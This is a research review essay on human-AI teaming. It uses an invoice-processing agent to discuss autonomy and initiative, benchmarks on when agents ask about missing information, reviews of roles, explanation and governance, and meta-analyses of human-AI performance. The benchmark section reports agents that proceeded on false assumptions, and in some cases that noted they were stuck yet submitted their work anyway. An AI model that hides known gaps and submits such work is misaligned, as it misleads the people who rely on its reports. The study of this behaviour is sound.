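An agent's freedom to raise a question about an invoice is separate from its freedom to pay it. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, treats autonomy and initiative as two design dimensions, and defines autonomy as how large a task the AI carries out independently. Combining the two gives four patterns, which would look roughly like this at the invoice desk.

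| Pattern | Autonomy | Initiative | On the invoice desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Low | Low | The clerk tells the agent to match one invoice and checks the result |
| Delegation | High | Low | The clerk hands over the weekly batch, and the agent processes it alone |
| Assistance | Low | High | The agent watches the incoming mail and reports a changed account, but cannot pay |
| Co-creation | High | High | The agent starts reorganizing the month's payments, and the clerk revises its plan |

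Weiss recommends starting with instruction, because much of what an expert knows is hard to put into words. The expert gives the AI a prompt, sees where the result differs from what she intended, and revises the prompt. Once she has described a task well enough, she can delegate it and check a sample of the results. The patterns are conceptual, and Weiss has not tested them in an experiment. They also require an expert who can judge the output, so they do not directly apply to a new clerk.

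Feng and colleagues propose five user roles that measure an agent's autonomy, but initiative does not rise steadily along that scale. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, and the agent may suggest an action unprompted but may not carry it out until she approves. Communication is most frequent when the user is a collaborator and declines as she becomes an approver and then an observer. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even an agent at the highest level may have started work only because someone told it to, which Weiss would call delegation.

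This matters when a company sets an agent's permissions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. However, an agent's autonomy level does not show how often it will interrupt people. The invoice company could let its agent report any suspicion at any time but forbid it to pay into a new account. Weiss's single measure of initiative is also too coarse, because starting a conversation and starting a bank transfer carry very different risks. Workers may also resent an action they did not request, even when it proves useful.

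### Whether agents ask when information is missing

Feng and colleagues leave open when an agent should consult its user. They suggest testing an agent first without help and then with increasing help, until it reaches a required success rate. Several research teams have since built a different kind of test, in which they remove information from a task and record whether the agent asks for it.

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) adapted 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Human annotators put three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps a necessary value was missing, in 36% the request was ambiguous, and in 22% the instructions contradicted each other. The invoice company's €10,000 rule would contradict a hold on every changed account in the same way.

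The agents could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied the missing information if a question addressed one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues compared four models under these conditions with the same models given all the information from the start. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Software tasks passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved |
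|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The drop is so large partly because Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that agents could almost never pass without asking, and because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. The results therefore do not show how often agents fail on ordinary office work, but they do show that these models, from early 2026 or before, often carried on when they lacked something essential. An automated analysis of the failures found that the GPT models mostly acted on false assumptions, while Claude more often recognized that it was stuck. In 45% of the failures that the analysis classed as alignment problems, Claude noted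 this in its reasoning and submitted its work anyway.

Asking about everything would not have earned a good score either. Trinh and colleagues score an agent by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it resolves and the share of its questions that are relevant, so the score stays low if either share is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Claude had the best score on the database tasks, at 57.5%.

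They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. By Horvitz's formula, the first two amounts alone make a question worth asking when it has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database work also helped it with software. But the reward is the same for every gap, so asking about a missing account number would earn no more than asking about a missing cost code. An agent that handles payments would need training that takes the stakes into account.

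### When an answer comes too late

The timing of a question can matter as much as its content. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by giving agents missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agents would have asked for it. They used 84 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks, in more than 6,000 runs with up to four models. The information arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the model normally needed.

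They expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits to a course of action. If 60% of the agent's steps so far depend on the missing fact, an answer is worth at most 40% of its initial value in their model. The goal of a task affects nearly every later step, so an agent should need to know it early. A missing data source affects fewer steps, and the agent may find some of the data by exploring.

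Results from one benchmark of short tasks with software tools fit this well. Agents passed 40% of the tasks without knowing the goal and 80% with full information. They passed 78% when they learned the goal after 10% of the work, but only 50% when they learned it after 30%, and learning it after 70% made no difference. Providing missing input data still helped slightly until about halfway through the work. These figures come from only 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for input data.

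Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than no answer, but their own results on repairing software contradict this. Agents passed 46% of the tasks without knowing the goal and 71% when they learned it after 90% of the work. An agent can rewrite code it got wrong, which may explain the difference. The invoice agent cannot take back a transfer after four o'clock, so asking early probably matters more for payments.

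An agent doesn't necessarily have to ask all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude ask about the database tasks after reading only the descriptions, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. Many gaps became visible only during the work. At the invoice desk, the agent can ask on Tuesday morning whether to pay on the due date or early for a discount, but it can't ask about the packaging supplier's new account until it has opened the invoice.

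Gulati and colleagues also observed three models in 300 sessions where the models could ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Claude asked halfway through. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task lacked some information, so asking in half the sessions is not obviously too often. They also conclude that the models asked about goals too late. However, these sessions used simulated office tasks, on which learning the goal had not reliably helped at any point. The evidence for a best moment to ask about goals comes from other kinds of work.

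In both studies, the simulated user gave correct answers and never got tired, like the perfectly attentive clerk in the first two rows of the table of thresholds. An agent that scores well in them could still ask more questions than a real clerk can answer carefully.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that poor judgement about asking is a flaw in the models themselves, but they ran every model inside the same surrounding software. *AM-Bench* (2026) varies both the model and this software, called a harness, which gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Across 48 tasks with missing information, the same change of harness could raise one model's success and lower another's. An advantage with complete instructions sometimes disappeared when the instructions were incomplete. The invoice company would therefore learn more from testing its own model and harness together on invoices with details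 removed than from a published score for the model.

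## What reviews of the research say about roles, explanation and governance

Tests of individual agents reveal little about how people and AI organize their work together, but literature reviews collect results from many studies of that question. Reviewers have written a great deal about explanation, less about roles and very little about governance, meaning who authorizes an agent and checks its work. They also disagree about which studies concern teams at all. Shi and DiFranzo are therefore only partly right that recent surveys highlight explainability, role clarity and governance as persistent challenges.

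### What researchers count as a team

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 53 papers reporting 54 experiments on human-AI teams. They sorted the experiments using a scheme psychologists developed for human teams, which records how members depend on each other, whether they could swap roles, who leads, and how they communicate. Five types of team appeared in at least three experiments each.

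| Type | Experiments | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI recommends, then the person decides | The AI suggests which breed of dog a photograph shows |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely and share leadership | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer fly a reconnaissance mission |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI need each other's contributions, and one of them leads | Each controls different steps in a cooking game |
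| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI have the same role and share leadership | Both drive cars in a football video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members have the same role and share leadership | Several people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

The largest group is hard to tell apart from ordinary use of a tool, because the person could do the whole task alone and always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli start from an earlier review's definition, which requires people and AI to work interdependently and to have "unique and complementary capabilities". Applied strictly, this definition would exclude the assistant experiments, because the AI is only a tool, and both equanimity types, because the AI does the same job as the people. Together these make up 25 of the 54 experiments, or 46%.

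Excluding teams whose members do the same job seems too strict. Two clerks who both process invoices are a team even though either could do the other's work. Under the definition of teaming used here, the pair in the football game would probably count, since each depends on the other, sees what the other is doing and can start a move. Most of the assistant experiments would not count, because the AI gives its recommendation and takes no further part in the decision.

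The dispute affects what a company can learn from this research. An experiment on sharing leadership in a football game is weak evidence of how a clerk should treat an agent's recommendations, and Hughes and Habli warn against applying findings from one type of team to another. Their classification is tentative, since one of the two did all the coding and another reader might have placed some experiments differently.

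A review's search terms also determine which studies it includes. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten overlapping concepts, including human-machine collaboration, human-autonomy teaming and human-machine symbiosis. Hughes and Habli searched only for "human-AI team" and its variants, and left out papers on human-AI collaboration. They also discarded 111 papers that used the phrase for the performance of a system involving people and AI but never described how the two worked together. Their sample therefore consists of experiments on arrangements that researchers called teams, and it may miss identical arrangements with other names.

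### How people and agents get their roles

In the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, people usually managed and the AI usually advised. People managed others in 20 experiments and advised in four, while the AI managed in two and advised in 32. One member led throughout in 29 experiments, and several members led together in 22. Leadership rotated in only three, although under the definition that Hughes and Habli quote, roles should adapt throughout the work.

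Scientific research has a similar division of labour. *A Survey of Human-AI Collaboration for Scientific Discovery* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 papers from the natural sciences, published between 2015 and 2025. It distinguishes four roles that either a person or an AI can take. An informer summarizes data, an explorer searches for promising candidates, an evaluator judges them, and a controller runs the workflow. For example, one system proposes a route for making a molecule, and chemists judge whether it is feasible and replace any steps that are not.

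People mostly evaluated and controlled, while the AI mostly informed and explored. Shi, Ren and colleagues say the AI rarely evaluated because models are overconfident, reason poorly about causes and have trouble with the unwritten standards of a scientific field. An invoice agent has similar limits. It can find every bill that differs from its purchase order, but the clerk can better judge whether the cleaners did an acceptable job.

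Roles also differed between stages of research. When scientists looked for patterns, the AI usually summarized data and people explored it. When they formed hypotheses, the AI proposed candidates and people judged them. During experiments, people and the AI often shared control, as when an AI adjusted an electron microscope's settings while a scientist directed the beam.

Shi, Ren and colleagues conclude that roles shift as uncertainty falls and tasks become more structured. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They assigned each paper to a stage and compared the stages, so they were mostly comparing different systems, not following one team from first observation to final experiment. They also left out fully automated systems, so their sample cannot show how often scientific work requires a person at each stage.

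They found that designers usually fix the roles in advance. They consider this a poor fit for research, where goals and methods change along the way, and want people and AI to renegotiate roles as they work. Signals for a change could include the task's difficulty, the model's confidence, the experiment's risk and the person's mental workload. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), another review, likewise treats task and role development as one of four phases in a team's life. The National Academies committee also noted that a team's tasks and membership often change over time.

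None of these reviewers shows that teams with changing roles do better than teams with fixed ones. Shi, Ren and colleagues also do not say who would approve a change. Suppose the invoice agent returned bills to the clerk whenever its confidence fell. The clerk might have ten bills to check one afternoon and 60 the next. Even if the company had listed the permitted changes in advance, as in coactive design, the agent would still have to announce each change.

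### What an interface should show

An explanation helps a user only if she gets it in a usable form while she can still act on it. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three concepts that researchers often conflate. Model explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its results. An explanation presents some of that reasoning as text, an image or speech. An explainable interface fits explanations to a particular user and task, and lets the user tell the machine what she intends.

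At the invoice desk, a list of the features that led the agent to flag a bill as doubtful would belong to model explainability. The sentence "This account number differs from the one in last year's contract" would be an explanation. A screen that showed this sentence alongside both account numbers and a stop button well before four o'clock would be an explainable interface.

Kong and colleagues do not sort explanations by when people need them, but their examples suggest different needs before, during and after an action.

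Before the machine acts, a person needs to know what it plans to do and what it cannot do. The clerk should see which payments the agent has scheduled, and should know that it can compare account numbers but cannot confirm who owns an account. Otherwise she may think a green tick beside an invoice means the agent has confirmed the account's owner.

During an action, the person working with the agent needs to know what it has noticed, how it interprets this and what it expects to happen next. Kong and colleagues describe a design framework that bases these needs on the three levels of situation awareness. They add that the amount of detail should depend on the person's workload. An operator who is concentrating hard may need only the key facts.

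Kong and colleagues also distinguish soft protection, in which a machine warns people during an action, from hard protection, in which it prevents the dangerous act. A person who misunderstands the situation can override a warning, while a block may surprise someone unfamiliar with the system. An agent that blocks a payment should therefore immediately tell the clerk that it has done so and why, or she may assume that the bank's website has failed and send the money by hand.

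After an agent acts, people need to reconstruct what happened. A training program for infantry commanders let users click on computer-controlled soldiers after a mission and read why each had acted as it did. Kong and colleagues also discuss counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. An invoice agent might report that it would have paid a bill if the account number had matched the contract. These explanations can help people understand a decision, challenge it, or get a different one next time. But many of the methods for producing counterfactuals lack a sound basis in causal theory, so the stated reason may not be the real one.

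Different people also need different explanations. Kong and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, developers, regulators and insurers, and technically skilled operators such as pilots. The clerk may need one sentence about the new account. The person who configures the agent needs to know which rule it applied, and an auditor needs to know who set that rule.

No single form of explanation was best across the studies in their survey. In one on self-driving cars, explaining the car's intentions raised trust the most, while a mixture of explanations gave people the best overall understanding. In another, on an interface for heart disease, non-experts were more satisfied with the explanations than experts were. An explanatory interface for a video game increased users' trust and acceptance, but didn't necessarily make them think the system was more accurate.

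These results mostly concern what people felt or understood, and Kong and colleagues caution that people can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it correctly. Even an interface that people like is a poor one if it doesn't help the team do its job better. Testing whether explanations help people catch errors requires separate experiments.

An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output, often fail to show that the model relied on a sensitive attribute such as race. Language models can turn technical results into readable sentences, but they may invent details, which Kong and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

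Kong and colleagues also want the machine to use cameras, eye movements, heart rate or brain activity to estimate whether its user is tired, distracted or upset, and to adjust its explanations accordingly. This may be reasonable for a pilot, whose inattention can kill people, but it would be intrusive for an accounts clerk, and the company could learn much the same from how many bills she has left to process.

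### Who sets permissions and keeps records

Few of these reviewers say who should hold authority over an agent. The National Academies committee stressed that military personnel need to understand and control AI effectively, but this concerns oversight during an operation more than who authorized the system. Kong and colleagues separate accountability from liability, which concerns legal or financial obligations. They mention European data protection law and American rules for medical devices, and call for closer links between researchers, companies and regulators, but neither they nor the committee say who in a company may raise an agent's payment limit.

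Shi, Ren and colleagues consider it inadequate for scientists merely to declare that they used AI. They say a record should include the questions the scientists asked, all the alternatives the AI generated, and every point where a person stepped in, changed a suggestion or rejected one. The alternatives show what the person could have chosen. If the invoice agent offered both to pay the packaging supplier and to hold the bill, a log of completed payments would show only that the money left. A fuller log would show that the clerk was also offered the option to hold the bill and approved the payment anyway, perhaps four seconds after the options appeared.

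They propose standard, auditable procedures for such records but do not say who should keep or audit them. Their proposal also comes from science, where the aims include reproducing results and giving credit fairly. A company would also need to record who authorized the agent to act, since a complete list of prompts and answers might not include that.

Hughes and Habli's data suggest one reason why experiments help so little. None of the 54 experiments had an external manager, who in the psychologists' scheme leads a team without being a member. At the invoice desk, this is the finance manager, who sets the payment rules but processes no invoices. Researchers have therefore studied people who supervise an AI within a task much more than people who decide what the AI is allowed to do.

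The gap may continue. Hughes and Habli's 12-question checklist for describing a human-AI team covers goals, roles, leadership and communication. It has no question about who sets permissions, keeps the records or answers for the result, though Hughes and Habli argue that clearer definitions would help regulators and courts assign responsibility.

For now, companies have to borrow practices from other fields. Accountants, for instance, commonly separate approving a payment from checking it afterwards. The finance manager could set the agent's limits, the payment system could keep a log that neither the manager nor the clerk can edit, and an auditor could read a sample of it each month.

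### Whether surveys find these three challenges persistent

Shi and DiFranzo cite two surveys for their claim, one by Kong and colleagues and one by Shi, Ren and colleagues. Two of the other reviews can also be compared.

| Review | Roles | Explanation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Not on their list of challenges | Main subject | Brief discussion of regulation and policy |
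| Shi, Ren and colleagues | Designers fix roles too rigidly | Secondary subject | Call for auditable records |
| Chen and colleagues | Role allocation is a key challenge | A key challenge | Not among the key challenges in their summary |
| Hughes and Habli | Main subject, with leadership and interdependence | Not part of their classification | Clearer definitions would help assign responsibility |

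The two cited surveys together touch on roles, explanation and governance, but neither presents them as a set. Kong and colleagues list eight challenges, most of which concern how to produce, present, personalize and evaluate explanations. Shi, Ren and colleagues object that roles are too fixed, but a fixed role can still be clear. If the invoice company announced that only the clerk may approve new accounts and never changed this rule, everyone would know it, even on days when it left 50 bills waiting.

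Chen and colleagues provide better support on explanation and roles, which are two of the three challenges they name. The third is benchmarking. But on roles they discuss allocation, the choice of who does what, and a company can allocate roles well without telling anyone what they are. They also report that Berretta and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, sorted the field into five clusters of research: human factors, task variables, explainability, robotics, and the effects of AI on human perception. Only explainability directly matches one of the three challenges.

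Two surveys published less than two years apart are weak evidence that a problem is "persistent". The concern with understanding machines is certainly old, since Klein, Woods and colleagues were asking for predictable automation and common ground in 2004. These reviews don't show a comparable history for governance.

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-teaming* that adding an AI teammate often reduces a team's coordination, communication and trust. They also find that trust in the AI tends to fall over time because people overestimate its abilities at first. Clearer roles might help with coordination, but a company would also have to correct those early expectations.

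How often reviewers mention a problem does not measure how much harm it does. One failure can also fit several categories. The fraudulent packaging invoice could count as a failure of role clarity, because nobody knew who compared account numbers; of explanation, because the screen did not show the change; or of governance, because nobody had approved the rule that let the agent pay. To estimate harm, researchers would have to compare outcomes across studies, as Vaccaro and colleagues did for team performance, or count losses in real workplaces.

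The underlying studies are also very unlike most office work. In 34 of the 54 experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, the team was one person and one AI, and games were the most common application. Not all the papers said how long the team was meant to last, so Hughes and Habli instead judged whether people would do the task once or regularly in real life. Many participants had probably never worked with the AI before. Such experiments can test whether people understand a new system, but not whether a clerk still checks its work after a year.

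An earlier review, *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022), has similar limits. It covered the experimental research of its time, and Chen and colleagues report that most of its 76 studies took place in laboratories. Hughes and Habli's search ended in April 2025, and much of the AI in their sample classified images or played a game. Shi, Ren and colleagues accepted a preprint only if it had more than 100 citations, which favours older preprints.

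Newer reviews, such as *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), concentrate on systems built from language models. They can bring the literature closer to current agents, but they can only cover studies that researchers have already done, so they cannot show how the roles of an agent and its users change over a year if nobody has observed them for that long.

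## Experiments on whether human-AI teams perform better

To find out whether its clerk and agent work well as a team, the invoice company needs to measure how the clerk does alone, how the agent does alone, and how they do together. Many researchers don't measure how the AI does alone, so they can show that it helped the person, but not that the team did better than the AI would have without the person.

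### Synergy and augmentation

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards: human augmentation, in which a person does better with an AI than without it, and synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which people from the same participant pool used equally accurate AI systems on different tasks.

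| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right | Augmentation only |
| Identifying birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right | Synergy |

For every 100 hotel reviews, the AI helped people get 14 more right. But it would have got another four right if nobody had changed its answers. A person who reviews an AI's answers can change its score in only two ways:

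team score = AI's score + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

On the hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, for a net loss of four correct answers per 100. On the birds, their changes produced a net gain of 17 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

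That judgement has to be about individual cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining two answers depends only on each party's overall accuracy. If the clerk knows only that the agent is right on 90% of bills and she is right on 75%, she has no reason to overrule it on any particular bill. She can improve on its work only if she knows something about the bill in front of her, as she did with the cleaning bill.

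Accuracy also leaves out the cost of working together. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI agents in scientific teams, defines a team's value as its advantage over its best member minus the cost of collaborating. If the clerk's checks save €300 a week more than the agent would have saved alone, but take €400 of her time, the company is better off without the checks. Augmentation is still a useful standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the company cannot choose the agent alone.

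### A software pilot in a crew of three

Before language models were common, researchers working with the US Air Force tested a software pilot as part of a three-member crew. The crew operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets during 40-minute missions (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*). The navigator planned the route and set limits on speed and altitude, the pilot flew the aircraft, and the photographer operated the camera. They communicated by text chat.

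For each target, the navigator gives the pilot the necessary information, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer tells both of them whether the picture is good. This is hard interdependence, because no member can do the job alone.

The software pilot was a large model of human thought processes, with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889, while human pilots in one of the project's experiments averaged 767. Because the partners were different, these scores are better evidence of its flying than of its teamwork. Cooke and colleagues expected it to do better independently than in a team, where they predicted it would offer and request information at the wrong times and give its teammates too little support.

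*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared crews that had a software pilot, an inexperienced human pilot, or an experimenter serving as an experienced pilot. Over a whole mission, the crews with the software pilot did about as well as those with the inexperienced human, but they processed individual targets less efficiently. The crews with the experienced pilot generally did best.

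The software pilot did not readily volunteer information. If a pilot changes altitude without saying so, the photographer has to notice, ask and adjust the camera while the target approaches. The invoice agent would cause a similar delay if it reported a rejected bank login only when the clerk asked why nothing had been paid.

Human crew members can also make coordination worse. In an earlier experiment from the same project, some participants were told that their human teammate was software. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reports preliminary observations that these participants ignored the supposed machine and sent it terse messages.

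The 2018 experiment had no software-only crew, so it could not test for synergy. Its software is now obsolete, but the much newer models that Trinh and colleagues tested also often failed to speak up.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. This gave 370 comparisons, which they expressed as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, corrected for small samples. A positive *g* means the person and AI together did better.

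Human-AI teams did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Experiments included | *g*, compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, where people chose among set options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended | +0.19, not reliably different from zero |
| Person stronger than AI alone | +0.46 |
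| AI stronger than person alone | −0.54 |

The result for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, but it differs reliably from the result for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a writer or artist can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

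In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Hughes and Habli would class many of these systems as AI assistants, so the meta-analysis is stronger evidence against asking people to approve or reject an AI's answers than against sharing work with it. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but not reliably different from zero.

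Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to performance. This result casts some doubt on the view of many researchers that explanation is the main challenge in teaming.

The average is a limited guide for any one company because results varied enormously between experiments. Comparing the team with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone also slightly favours the solo side, because luck may have raised the higher score. Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, which are the tasks that most obviously need a team. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the experiments mostly used classifiers and predate the most advanced language models, so the figures may not describe work with current systems.

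### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Two later experiments used language models on tasks closer to office work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues report a trial in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, worked on real product problems from their own business units. The trial took place in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced.

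| Arm | Average quality, compared with a person alone | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. When one person was already using AI, adding a second made almost no difference to average quality, though it may have produced a larger number of outstanding proposals. The evidence for that is weaker because, although pairs with AI reached the top 10% reliably more often than individuals without AI, their lead over individuals with AI and pairs without it could be due to chance.

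The AI also changed what people proposed. Among people working alone without it, researchers favoured technical solutions and commercial staff favoured commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used it. Pairs with AI produced a more even mix of the two than pairs without it, perhaps because one partner was less likely to dominate. People who used the AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration, even though they were less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%.

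Each person or pair produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% in the arms with AI. The AI arms still produced better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

The experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues shows augmentation but cannot show synergy, because it had no AI-only arm. In many submissions, the AI had written more than three quarters of the sentences. If the AI had worked on the same problems alone, it might have scored lower than the people using it, or just as high.

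### Advertisements made with an unknown partner

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied an agent that could act in a shared workspace. In October 2024, they randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit a finished advertisement. Participants did not know what kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those paired with the agent guessed correctly.

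According to the study's October 2026 revision, people working with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs. Because a human pair has two workers, a person and an agent together produced about three-quarters as many advertisements as the average human pair. Both partners in a human pair had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down.

Raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ reliably in clicks, cost per click or viewing time.

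Communication changed more than results did. People paired with an agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs, and more of these were about the task, such as instructions and plans. A larger share of messages in human pairs were social or emotional. People paired with an agent also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, and their partner did 58% of the text work, compared with 50% in human pairs.

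Human-AI teams tended to do better work when they exchanged more messages about the task, while human pairs tended to produce more when they had more friendly conversation. Ju and Aral sometimes describe this as an effect of communication style, but they did not assign the styles at random. People who were already good at using AI may have written more instructions.

Neither this experiment nor the one with the software pilot had a solo arm of either kind, so the three experiments leave different gaps:

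| Experiment | Person alone | People together | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNeese and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ju and Aral | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Ju and Aral's results suggest that an agent can partly replace a second person, but they do not show how much the person and the agent each contributed to their joint work. GPT-4o is also an old model, and later models may not have its weakness with images.

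### Whether stronger models strengthen the case for a team

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a new meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and updates itself as studies appear. It included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

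The second figure is lower than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but this doesn't show that teams have got worse, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap and leaving out unusual experiments raises the second figure to −0.20. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, compared with 451 that could show augmentation. The new analysis also included only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review takes time, many of them probably used models that companies have since replaced.

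AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent from another developer agreed with 83% of the decisions on whether to include a paper after reading it in full, so the totals may contain errors.

In the new analysis, people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. Dividing the work into subtasks was associated with greater augmentation and synergy. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation, a link the 2024 analysis had not found. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

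A stronger agent could help the clerk while reducing her contribution. For example, suppose she gets 75 of 100 bills right alone. When she reviews the agent's answers, she corrects half its errors but changes one in ten of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Agent alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Clerk and agent together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 right | 15 | 7 | 78 right |
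| 90 right | 5 | 9 | 86 right |
| 98 right | 1 | 9.8 | 89.2 right |

The clerk and the agent do better together when the agent is better, but she adds eight right answers to the weakest agent's score and takes almost nine from the strongest agent's. To improve on the strongest agent's score, she would have to spoil fewer than one of its 98 right answers. A careful clerk would probably overrule a better agent less often, but that agent's remaining errors might also be harder to spot.

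People can still improve on what AI achieves alone when the task suits them. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found that mixed groups of people and AI averaged about 88 on a creative search task, while groups of only Gemini 2.5 Flash or only GPT 5.1 agents averaged about 65. Combining the two models raised the score only to 73, so mixing models did not make up for the absence of people. Newer models might do better, and this comparison alone does not establish synergy, which also requires mixed groups to outperform people working without AI.

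Adding members does not automatically improve a team's performance. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions of data-analysis work in which software played the human members. Larger teams could do worse when nothing organized their work. Results improved when the teams had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams of three. The benefit could be smaller with real people.

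Current models are also becoming better at teamwork. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared them with human participants from earlier, mostly small studies. On three of six tasks, every model succeeded in every run, whereas the human participants had sometimes failed. The models did worse when they had to solve a problem created by a teammate. These comparisons do not show whether a person and a model together perform better than either alone.

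None of these studies changed only the strength of the model while keeping the people and the task the same. Together, they suggest that stronger models weaken the case for having a person review decisions that the AI already makes better than the person does. The case for dividing the work weakens less, provided that the person knows something the agent doesn't or can do something it can't. For example, the clerk keeps her advantage on the cleaning bills until someone records the cleaners' hours where the agent can read them.

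## Experiments on human intervention and correction

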